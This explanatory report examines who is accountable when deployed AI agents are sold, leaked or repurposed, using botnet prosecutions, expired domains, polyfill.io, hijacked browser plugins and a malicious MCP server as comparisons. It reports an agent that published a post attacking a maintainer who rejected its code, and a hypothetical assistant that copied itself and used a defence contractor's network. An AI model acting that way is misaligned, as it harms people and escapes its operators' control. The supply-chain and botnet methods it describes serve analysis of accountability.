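# Accountability when deployed AI agents change hands or are repurposed

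## What changes hands when an AI agent is sold, leaked or repurposed?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, with little step-by-step direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls the underlying language model a "copilot" that produces content on request, and the agent an "autopilot" that can pursue an open-ended goal. Agents can run for months or years, and in that time they can change hands or be repurposed. An owner may sell an agent or go out of business, an employee may leak its files, an intruder may steal its passwords, or the same company may give it a different job. An agent has several parts that do not all move together, so who is accountable for it afterwards depends a good deal on which parts moved.

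Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service agent. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further, on past customer chats. It gives the agent a web domain, an e-mail account and a key to a payment service. For a year the agent answers questions about late parcels and issues refunds. Then the shop sells the agent, with its domain and accounts, to a recruitment firm, which rewrites the instructions so that the agent ranks job applicants. An applicant ranked last for a bad reason may want someone to complain to.

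### The parts of an agent

The model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. The shop holds them as a file, which it can send to the recruiter, subject to the original developer's licence. The shop still has its own copy unless somebody deletes it. If the shop had instead rented a closed model over the internet, it would have had no weights to sell, and the recruiter would have needed its own contract with the company that trained the model.

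The harness is the program around the model that passes it instructions and lets it use tools. The shop can hand this over like any other code it has the rights to, and again it keeps a copy. Memory is a separate set of files. Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, keeps its memory on the user's own machine, as It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* explains. Anyone who copies such files also gets the history in them. The shop's files contain customers' addresses and complaints, which privacy law may well forbid it to pass to a recruiter.

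An account is an entry in another company's database, so the shop may transfer it only if that company's terms allow it. An access key is a string of characters that two people can hold at once, so if the recruiter never asks the payment service for a new key, the shop's old one keeps working for both of them. Hosting is usually governed by a contract too, but the contents of a server are easy to copy. A domain name has only one registered holder at a time, so the shop loses it once the registrar, the company that manages the registration, changes the entry.

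Customers and spam filters attach reputation to an agent's domain and accounts, so it moves with them and nobody can transfer it directly. Residual trust is the trust that people and machines still place in a name, domain or account after its owner has changed.

Clawdbot also shows how a name can change hands without the software behind it. Its author, Peter Steinberger, had to rename the project after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the name. According to Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign*, the project's X handle and its organisation name on the code-hosting site GitHub were both briefly available during the change, and attackers took them within seconds. (It's FOSS reports that the GitHub name was Steinberger's personal one.) The code was already public, so the attackers gained only a name that people already followed. Protos'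 *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reported soon afterwards that the GitHub problem was resolved and that the X account would probably take another day.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that owning ordinary property usually includes the power to transfer, modify or destroy it. The shop has that power over only some parts of its agent. It can alter its copy of the weights, but it cannot recall the original model from everyone else who downloaded it, and it cannot sell an account if the platform refuses.

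### Why an agent is unlike a car

After selling an agent, the seller may still run an identical copy, either on purpose or because somebody forgot a backup server. A transcript of a harmful conversation might then fit either copy. The weights, code and memory determine what an agent does, but they are easy to copy. The domain and accounts by which outsiders recognise the agent are mostly harder to copy, so they are better evidence of which copy acted. A cloned agent that carries the original's credentials is a separate problem for identity schemes.

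*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later, the FBI arrives to ask why the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents that probed nearby access points no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Swarms of agents are already possible, and the paper cites Kimi K2.5, a commercial model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

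When an agent is sold, its lasting copies matter more than its temporary ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which often end with their task, from copies that persist in their own workflows, and notes that the legally responsible person may not know such a copy exists. A seller could therefore promise in good faith to delete every copy and unknowingly break that promise.

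### Ways control can move

A transfer is any change in who controls an agent or one of its parts. Repurposing means giving an existing agent or model a goal it was not deployed for, and it can happen without a transfer. The recruiter's purchase involved both.

| Event | Who has control before | Who has control after | What the earlier holder still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the agent | Seller | Buyer, over the copy and accounts in the sale | Often a full copy of weights, code and memory |
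| Sale of the company that owns it | The company, under its old owners | The same company, under new owners | The company has everything; the old owners should have nothing |
| Leak of the files | Operator | Operator, plus anyone who obtains the files | Everything, but no longer exclusively |
| Theft of accounts or keys | Operator | Thief, alone or alongside the operator | The files, and any account it can recover |
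| Abandonment | Operator | Nobody in practice, though a host may be able to switch it off | Perhaps legal ownership |
| Fine-tuning by a stranger | Developer, over its own copy | Stranger, over the modified copy | The original model, with no hold on the new version |
| New task, same operator | Operator | The same operator | Everything |

The sale of a company is the easiest of these to miss, because the domain registration and the contracts still correctly name the same legal entity, although different people now decide what the agent does. Outsiders can see even less when the same operator gives an agent a new task. If the shop itself had started using the agent to rank job applicants, even an accurate register of agent owners would have shown no change.

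When an agent is leaked or a stranger fine-tunes it, someone new holds a version of it while the original holder keeps theirs. The developer of an open-weight model may never know who has altered it. If someone steals the operator's account, the operator can be locked out and unable to stop the agent, despite having the best claim to it.

Most of what researchers have written about abandoned agents is speculative. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) addresses the same situation with a rule that every agent must have a human owner, but concedes that the infrastructure beneath such agents leaves no way to enforce it. Ordinary property principles offer a starting point. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan" AI and concludes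 that, if the agent counts as property, the company that made it and uses it as a tool is responsible for the resulting liabilities. This approach works only while such a company exists and can be identified.

### Developers, operators, principals and the EU's terms

A developer builds a model or the software around it, and an agent often has several developers. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, divides the work among a trainer who sets the weights, a host who decides how to serve the model, an agent developer who writes the harness, and a user who supplies the prompt. All of them shape what the agent does. The shop is an agent developer, and it is also a downstream modifier because it fine-tuned somebody else's model.

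The operator is the person or organisation that currently runs the agent and can stop it. This is the shop before the sale and the recruiter after it. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. This is often the operator too, but if the recruiter screens candidates for a hospital, the hospital is arguably the principal. The term comes from American agency law, which, as Kolt explains, also requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent to consent. Software does not consent in that sense, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents do not qualify as legal agents.

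The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The shop was both provider and deployer of its customer-service agent. The recruiter is at least a deployer, and may also have become a provider, depending on the Act's tests for modification and change of purpose.

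### Three meanings of "responsible"

Regulatory duty is what the law requires of a party whether or not anything goes wrong. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes. Liability determines who pays after someone is harmed. Traceability is the ability to link an agent's conduct to an identifiable person or company. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. They treat it as a necessary first step, since a court may still decide that the identified person owes nothing.

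An obvious candidate for liability can still be impossible to trace. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from crabby-rathbun, the GitHub account of an agent running on OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot). Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh's own post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes it as "an AI agent of unknown ownership".

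The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. He called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts and rotated it between several AI models. If a court held the post defamatory, he would be the obvious person to sue, but Shambaugh still could not name him. Knowing which models the agent used would not have helped much in finding him, since they changed while the agent kept its name.

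The shop could be in the opposite position if nobody updates the domain registration after the sale. An angry applicant's search would then lead to the shop, which no longer runs the agent and perhaps owes the applicant nothing.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that there is always someone responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do, and a user who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. But a manual can't fully specify the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning in use. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this because the lift had changed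 its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for them, so society must either give them up, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. A second-hand agent seems especially difficult, since the recruiter takes over a model that one stranger trained and another fine-tuned, probably without anything like a complete manual.

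Many of the replies dispute the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reviews critics who point to strict liability, under which people and companies answer for outcomes they could not control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had lost control of the car but knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to autonomous systems but allows that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds an abundance of responsible people, because everyone who helped cause the harm and had an obligation to guard against it owes the victim an answer.

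These replies seem stronger for most transfers than for Matthias's lift, because people decide to sell an agent or give it a new task. The recruiter chose to put a customer-service agent to work on job applications, and could have foreseen that the agent might rank people badly. The replies seem weaker for leaks and abandonment, where whoever set the agent up may not have made a comparable decision.

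The remaining problem is often a lack of evidence. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares it to stepping in chewing gum, where somebody is to blame but left long ago. Suitable records usually make it possible to name a person or company, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for records of who changed which configuration, on which model version and with whose approval. Ordinary logs may not be detailed enough. In an example from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history shows that a message was sent but not which user request authorised its recipient. A sale adds another difficulty because the EU's six-month rule covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out. A shop that hands over its server with the agent may therefore give up the logs and, arguably,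 the duty to keep them.

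## What do botnet markets show about who is held responsible?

Criminals were buying, selling and renting out control over running software, in the form of botnets, long before anyone could sell an AI agent. A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and can command together without the owners' knowledge or permission. People use botnets to send spam, steal bank details or knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from thousands of machines at once, called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Police and researchers have pursued this trade for more than fifteen years, so there is some evidence about whom they could find and what prosecutors charged those people with.

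Different people often do the different jobs involved in running a botnet. One party writes the malware and another installs it on computers. Someone runs the control servers, which usually send commands to the infected machines. Customers rent the network for an attack or buy access to particular machines. The owner of an infected computer pays for its electricity and internet connection but has no control over how the malware uses them.

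### The pay-per-install market

By 2010 a malware author could pay a specialist to infect computers. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) describes the business. A client gave a pay-per-install service a program and paid to have it installed on a certain number of computers. Many services paid affiliates a commission for each computer they infected with the service's downloader, a small program that fetches and runs the clients' programs.

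The researchers wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four services. The programs requested the clients' files as an infected machine would but did not run them, and the team tried to avoid sending the confirmation that would have earned an affiliate a commission. Between August 2010 and February 2011, using connections in 15 countries, they collected more than a million files, 9,153 of them distinct. They ran the files in a closed test network and sorted them by the traffic they produced. The files from August alone included 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families on a list by the security company FireEye.

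A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the regions most in demand, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. At those rates, an operator who lost 10,000 American machines in a police raid could replace them for less than $2,000. Caballero and colleagues therefore thought cleaning up a botnet would achieve little while its operator could buy another. The services selling installations looked like better targets because there were fewer of them than there were malware families. But a closed service could easily reopen elsewhere, and one of the four had already traded under at least five brand names. The researchers therefore recommended finding and arresting the people in charge.

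Buyers had to share the machines. When Caballero and colleagues let one downloader run freely, at least ten other programs arrived within ten minutes, including downloaders for a rival service. An affiliate with their own botnet could sell installations on the same machines to several services while keeping their own malware running. Each sale gave another party control without removing anyone who already had it, much as the shop may keep a copy of the agent it sells. This also made malicious traffic harder to trace, since traffic from one home computer could come from any of a dozen programs with different owners. The team warns that analysts who don't record which program fetched which can easily blame the wrong one.

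The affiliates were easier to tell apart because each one's downloader carried an identifier, so that the service knew whom to pay. From these identifiers, the researchers discovered that affiliate 701 of a service they call LoaderAdv was also a customer of its rival GoldInstall, probably to buy installations cheaply and resell them. The researchers couldn't learn the affiliate's name from the identifier, but LoaderAdv presumably had some way to pay the affiliate.

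### Torpig and the domain names behind it

Torpig was malware that collected bank details and other private data. At regular intervals each infected computer generated a new list of domain names, tried them in turn, and took commands from the first server that gave a valid reply. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers took over the botnet by working out which names the machines would try next and registering them first. Stone-Gross told Dark Reading that the criminals had registered only a couple of names in advance (*Researchers Take Over Dangerous Botnet*). For ten days the machines connected to the researchers' servers, and the researchers observed more than 180,000 infections and recorded almost 70 gigabytes of data.

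The criminals got their botnet back without recovering those domains. A separate piece of malware called Mebroot could update Torpig, and Mebroot's controllers used it to send out a new version that looked for different domains. The researchers had control only while Torpig kept looking for the domains they held, so anyone who could change the software could take that control away.

### Mirai and the people who used its code

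In the summer and autumn of 2016, three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built a botnet called Mirai from hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders. Jha and White also ran a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017). The three used Mirai for their own attacks, and prosecutors also accused them of renting it out (Davis, 2017, *3 Plead Guilty in Mirai Botnet-Related Charges*). That autumn Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum, and other people have since used variants of it in attacks.

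All three Mirai defendants pleaded guilty in December 2017 to conspiring to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, by operating the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. Jha and Norman also admitted a second conspiracy involving a later botnet of more than 100,000 devices, used mainly for advertising fraud. Jha separately admitted attacking Rutgers University's network. Each plea concerned a botnet or an attack that the defendant had run himself.

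The department treats the men's involvement with the original Mirai as having ended when the code was posted. It announced no separate charge against the three for posting the code, and none for what strangers later did with it. This is weak evidence that an author can safely publish such code. FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017) reports that prosecutors had agreed to bring no additional charges against Jha in return for his plea. No court therefore had to decide whether he was responsible for the later attacks.

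The convictions did not take the Mirai code out of circulation. In July 2026, almost ten years after Jha posted it, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network known to have infected devices with Mirai variants (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

### 911 S5 and the sale of home connections

A residential proxy service routes a customer's traffic through somebody else's home internet connection, so websites receive the home's IP address (the number that identifies a connection) instead of the customer's. American prosecutors allege that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, built such a service, called 911 S5, on millions of infected Windows computers between 2014 and July 2022.

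The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* alleges that Wang spread his malware through VPN programs, including MaskVPN and DewVPN, and through pay-per-install services that bundled it with other files such as pirated software. He allegedly managed about 150 servers, roughly 76 of them leased from American companies, and made about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022 by selling access to the infected computers' addresses.

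Wang's customers used those addresses to hide while committing their own crimes. The United States estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from those addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. Investigators first looked at 911 S5 while investigating a much smaller scheme, in which people in Ghana and the United States used stolen credit cards to order goods from an online store for the American military.

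*Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment, lists the charges in the May 2023 indictment as three counts of conspiracy, covering computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and one count of aiding and abetting computer fraud. Singapore police arrested Wang in May 2024, and he has repeatedly objected to extradition, as Lum (2026) reports in *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*. In August 2026 he was still in custody awaiting a hearing on whether Singapore should send him to the United States, and no trial court had tested the allegations.

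The US Treasury also used a quicker tool, financial sanctions, against Wang, three companies linked to him and two associates. SoS-VO's *US Sanctions Three Chinese Men for Operating 911 S5 Botnet* says one associate was responsible for laundering the proceeds and the other held Wang's power of attorney.

When the Justice Department announced Wang's arrest, it announced no charges against the companies that had leased him servers, the pay-per-install services or any of his customers. It regarded the customers as criminals, so it probably left them out because they were hard to find. It treated the owners of the infected computers as victims and directed them to an FBI page where they could check whether they were affected. False unemployment claims had been filed through their IP addresses, which could have made the owners look responsible.

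Wang's alleged role went further than that of Mirai's creators after autumn 2016. They gave their code away, and strangers used it to run separate botnets. Wang allegedly kept his service running and took payment from customers while they committed fraud. This may be why the department gives the customers' crimes so much space in its case against him. The comparison is imperfect because Wang is also accused of writing the malware and infecting the machines, which would be serious offences even if he had never sold access.

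### Recent takedowns

In March 2026 authorities disrupted four botnets (Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad) whose operators had sold access to infected devices, CyberScoop reported. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers, but SecurityWeek noted that the Justice Department did not say whether anyone had been arrested. In May, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, over Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million Android devices.

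Butler is charged in the United States with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Paganini (2026) in *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet*. He also faces charges in Canada. Investigators linked him to the botnet through IP addresses, account records, payments and messages. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which publicly identified him in February, he had done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. Authorities also acted against businesses further down the chain, seizing domain names tied to nearly four dozen DDoS-for-hire services, at least one of which had allegedly worked with Kimwolf.

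Police have occasionally pursued the buyers themselves. SmokeLoader was a pay-per-install botnet run by someone known as "Superstar". After an international operation shut it down in 2024, Europol used a seized database to identify some of his customers, ITPro reports in *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. Police searched houses and detained several people.

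Sellers can make such records less useful. Customers of SocksEscort, a proxy network built on home and small-business routers, had to pay through a platform that accepted anonymous cryptocurrency payments, according to heise online's *Operation Lightning*. When authorities closed SocksEscort in March 2026, they seized 34 domains and 23 servers and froze $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. The routers' owners did not know that anyone was using their connections.

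Hosting companies can help the police. In May 2026, a Dutch provider took offline a botnet of more than 17 million devices and about 200 servers, and police seized several of the servers from the provider for investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026).

One of the latest large takedowns, on 31 August 2026, was of Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. Sality had no central server to seize because the infected machines passed instructions to one another. The security company CrowdStrike and its partners worked out how the machines communicated and used that network to cut more than 15,000 of them off from the people in control, as Martin (2026) explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. At its peak, the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels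 Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The authorities suspect the operators are Russian, but seem to have cut off their access without arresting them.

### How treatment differs by role

| Role | What the authorities did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the malware | Charged authors over botnets they ran themselves, with no separate charge for publishing code | Mirai |
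| Operator who sells or rents access | Made this person the main target, when they could find one | 911 S5, Kimwolf |
| Buyer or renter | Detained some buyers after seizing the seller's records | SmokeLoader |
| Hosting company | Obtained evidence or a shutdown from it, and announced no charge | 911 S5, the Dutch botnet |
| Owner of an infected device | Treated the owner as a victim | 911 S5, SocksEscort |

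Knowledge of the harm probably explains more of this than the power to stop it. The operator knows about the harm, while a hosting company that could switch off a server or a householder who could unplug a router may not. The table may also make buyers look safer than they are, since prosecutors can charge only the people they identify. It also doesn't show who must pay compensation, because a company that avoids prosecution might still lose a civil claim over someone else's crime.

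Selling access to a botnet did not relieve either party of responsibility. Police closed the SmokeLoader service and also pursued its customers.

### What carries over to AI agents

Running a botnet is unlawful from the first infection. Wang and Butler are accused of helping to take over other people's computers, which would be a crime even if nobody had paid them. The shop did nothing wrong by building a customer-service agent, and selling one is ordinary business as long as the shop respects its contracts and its customers' privacy. The botnet cases therefore give little reason to hold the shop responsible for how the recruiter ranks applicants.

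The leniency shown to device owners doesn't easily extend to the recruiter either, because those owners didn't know about the malware, whereas the recruiter bought its agent and chose its task. The device owners are more like a business whose agent a thief is secretly running with a stolen access key.

Software businesses aren't always clearly legal or illegal. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) examined four large networks that sold installations, bundling programs such as ad injectors with other software. Developers paid between 10 cents and $1.50 per installation. The study estimated that such networks drove more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Companies could similarly sell agents openly to buyers who use them in ways the public would never have agreed to.

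Some of the lessons depend on how software works, so they apply whether or not a sale is lawful. Prosecuting Mirai's creators did not remove the existing copies of its code, and the developer of an open-weight model could not recall copies of the model either. Torpig illustrates a practical risk for the recruiter, which might take over the agent's domain and assume that it has full control. If the shop's developers can still send the agent updates, they can change what it does or redirect it without using the domain, so the recruiter would need to cut off that access as well.

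The 911 S5 frauds are also a reason to be careful with the first name found in an investigation. A false claim led back to a householder who knew nothing about it, just as an outdated domain registration could lead an applicant to the shop. In both cases the address is evidence of a connection, but the person there may not have been in control.

Payment and account records were more useful for identifying people. Police identified SmokeLoader's customers from a seized database, and the case against Butler rests partly on his transactions. The shop and the recruiter have no reason to hide, so they should leave even better records, such as contracts and invoices. But a rejected job applicant can't seize servers or investigate accounts as police did, and can see only what the two companies are willing or legally required to show.

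## What happens when a trusted domain, browser extension or software package is sold?

People who install a browser extension agree to run it, unlike the owners of computers in a botnet. But they usually agree only once, and a year later the extension may belong to somebody else. Selling an extension, domain name or software package is normally lawful, so these markets resemble the shop's sale of its agent more closely than botnets do.

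### How residual trust builds up

A business registers a domain and runs a useful service on it. Customers bookmark the site, other websites load code from it, and staff open accounts elsewhere with e-mail addresses at the domain. Later the business sells the domain or forgets to renew it. Browsers and programs keep looking up the name, and the domain name system directs them to whatever server the new owner chooses. Nothing warns them that the owner has changed. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, explains that encryption doesn't help, because it protects messages only on their way to whoever now holds the domain.

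Suppose the shop sells its domain but keeps the payment service account it opened with an e-mail address at that domain. The recruiter could request a password reset and receive the link.

Lever, Walls and colleagues introduced the term "residual trust" in *Domain-Z* (2016). They compared 179 million domains that expired between November 2008 and July 2015 with 320,009 domains from eight public blacklists and 6.1 million that malware had contacted during researchers' tests. Of the blacklisted domains, 27,758 (8.7%) first appeared on a blacklist after they expired. Malware first contacted 238,279 domains (3.9% of the malware list) after they expired. There were 784 of the blacklist cases from 2009 through 2012, and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

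The team treats its totals as an upper limit because malware sometimes contacts harmless sites too. The totals also don't show why criminals chose these domains, and some may have just wanted a cheap name. The case studies are better evidence that a domain's old connections are dangerous. Lever and colleagues looked at about 40,000 plugins for Mozilla's browser and found 159 associated domains that had expired and were open for anyone to register. Some of the affected plugins had tens of thousands of installations, and a new domain owner might have been able to send them updates.

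A bad reputation can also pass to a new owner. In 2013 the makers of a Christian film bought a domain that an earlier owner had used for spam, and Facebook's automatic filters blocked the domain. Critics accused Facebook of censorship. The recruiter could have similar trouble if the shop's agent had sent too many unwanted e-mails.

So and colleagues tested what an attacker with little money could obtain. They registered 201 expired domains for $1,464.64, most of them in August and September 2019. They mostly chose names that had received more than a million recorded lookups before expiring but that professional buyers had passed over. They also ran servers without domain names to recognise traffic from bots that scan the whole internet. Over four months, the domains received about 650 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses. Most probably posed no serious risk, but one had served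 a common Android software library and another a computer-lab statistics service used by many universities.

In the first half of 2026, people re-registered about 50,400 expired generic domains (those ending in .com, .net and similar) every day, nearly a fifth of all new generic registrations, according to the security company Infoblox. Many of the buyers are investors or security researchers. Others are criminals, and Infoblox's *Sable Squirrel* (2026) estimates that one group spent $7 million on domains, including some that American government agencies and major charities had once owned. The daily figure excludes domains sold before they expire, which keep their original creation date, so an ordinary sale like the shop's is harder to detect than a lapse.

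### The sale of polyfill.io

A polyfill is code that adds a missing feature to an old browser. Andrew Betts built the polyfill.io service at the Financial Times in 2014, and website owners could use it by adding one line to their pages. Each visitor's browser then fetched the code it needed directly from polyfill.io. The newspaper handed the project to its long-time maintainer around 2023, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account.

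Betts warned website owners that same month to remove the service immediately. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other companies, offered a safe copy, which it describes in *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs*. Many websites kept the old line of code anyway.

On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that polyfill.io was sending some mobile visitors to a sports betting site through a fake Google Analytics address. Its report, *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), reproduces the code, which ignored desktop computers and anyone who seemed to be a site administrator. On most sites it selected every remaining visitor who had arrived from another website, and a random 10 to 20 per cent of the others, depending on the hour. If the code detected an analytics service, it waited before acting, presumably to stay out of the statistics. Website owners checking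 their own pages would probably have noticed nothing, and Sansec says somebody quickly deleted complaints from the project's GitHub page.

Sansec put the number of affected sites at more than 100,000. According to cside, that was only the default maximum number of results from a popular search tool, and its own search past the limit found more than 490,000. cside sells software for monitoring website scripts, so it benefits from a large number, but Censys' *July 2* (2024) reports an independent count of 384,773 hosts still linking to the script a week after Sansec's report. All three figures count websites or servers that used the service. Nobody has established how many visitors the code redirected, or whether Funnull served something worse to a few of them.

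Several companies stopped the attack within three days of the report. Google began blocking advertisements for online shops that used polyfill.io. Cloudflare (2024) automatically replaced links to polyfill.io with links to its own copy on websites whose traffic it handled. On 27 June the registrar Namecheap suspended the domain. But cside found 61,593 pages still linking to polyfill.io in May 2026, and they could be at risk again if someone malicious regained the domain.

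### Extensions and plugins

QuickLens was a Chrome extension that let users search for part of their screen with Google Lens. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer listed it for sale on the marketplace ExtensionHub on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The contact address on its Chrome Web Store page changed on 1 February 2026. Sixteen days later, according to SC Media, about 7,000 users received an update that kept the search function but removed security protections from the web pages they visited and tried to steal cryptocurrency. Google had given QuickLens a "featured" badge, which made it look more credible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. The extension is no longer in the store.

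The buyer of Essential Plugin, a collection of more than 30 plugins for the website software WordPress, waited much longer. An Indian team had built the collection over about ten years and listed the business on the marketplace Flippa after revenue fell by 35 to 45 per cent. In early 2025, a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for it. The plugins had 400,000 installations between them, as InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports.

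In anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, Austin Ginder, who manages WordPress sites, used backups to reconstruct what happened next. The buyer's first change to the code, on 8 August 2025, added a backdoor that let a remote server run commands on any website with the plugin. The public description of the update mentioned only a compatibility check. The backdoor did nothing for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026, the attacker used it to insert spam that only Google's search crawler could see. WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on 7 April and forced a repair onto users' sites the next day. The repair disabled the backdoor but left the spam on sites the attacker had already altered.

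Ginder compares the sale with one in 2017, when a buyer paid $15,000 for a plugin with 200,000 installations and filled it with advertisements for payday loans. All these examples come from people looking for attacks, so they are poor evidence of how often a sale leads to harm. Many buyers presumably just maintain what they bought.

### A tool for AI agents that changed

AI agents depend on other people's software too. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services such as e-mail. A program that provides such a connection is called an MCP server. A developer usually installs it once and then lets the agent use it without asking for permission each time.

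In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It let agents send e-mail through the company Postmark. Koi Security, which discovered the problem, says the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing e-mail to an address the developer controlled. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

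The package does not seem to have changed owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* attributes the working versions and the harmful one to the same independent engineer. NopalCyber (2025) instead says that someone had compromised the publisher's account, but Koi Security, which contacted the developer, describes him as the attacker. He had copied Postmark's public code and used the same name, and Postmark told customers that it had no connection with the package, Paubox reports. So at least some of the trust in the package was trust in Postmark.

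The publisher of the rogue Postmark-MCP package had little time to earn users' trust. He published the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*. That timeline fits poorly with Koi Security's description of a tool that developers relied on every day.

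A rule requiring notice of a new owner would not have helped here. Developers who kept their agents on an earlier version of the package would have avoided the e-mail theft, but they would also have missed any genuine security fixes. The package disappeared from npm after Koi Security got in touch, but copies already on developers' machines kept working, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. Anyone who buys a working agent should therefore check its installed tools as well as its instructions.

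### What registries and stores require

| System | Rule when control changes | What users learn |
|---|---|---|
| Generic domain that expires | The registrar must try to warn the old owner twice before expiry and once after. Anyone can register the name after a recovery period. | Nothing, unless they notice the site is down |
| Generic domain sold while active | The old holder normally has to approve the change. Registrars have often then blocked a move to another registrar for 60 days. | Nothing |
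| Chrome Web Store | The extension's page shows the new contact address. Chrome normally asks users to approve much broader permissions. | The new address, if they look for it |
| WordPress.org | No review of the new owner or their first changes | Nothing |
| npm | An existing owner can add a new maintainer | Usually nothing |
| Maven Central (Java packages) | The new holder of a domain can prove control and publish under the matching name. The old holder keeps access. | Nothing, since new versions look like ordinary updates |

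Expiry warnings often fail. Lever and colleagues describe owners whose only contact address was at the expiring domain. The recovery period works better because the domain usually stops working during it. Users of the image editor Gimp noticed its site was down in time for its owners to recover the name. But when the domain of one of Benedictine University's backup name servers expired, the other servers kept the university's site running, so nobody saw an outage. An advertising company bought the domain and received some of the university's traffic.

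The 60-day block gives the victim of a theft some time to object. It does much less for users when the sale is genuine.

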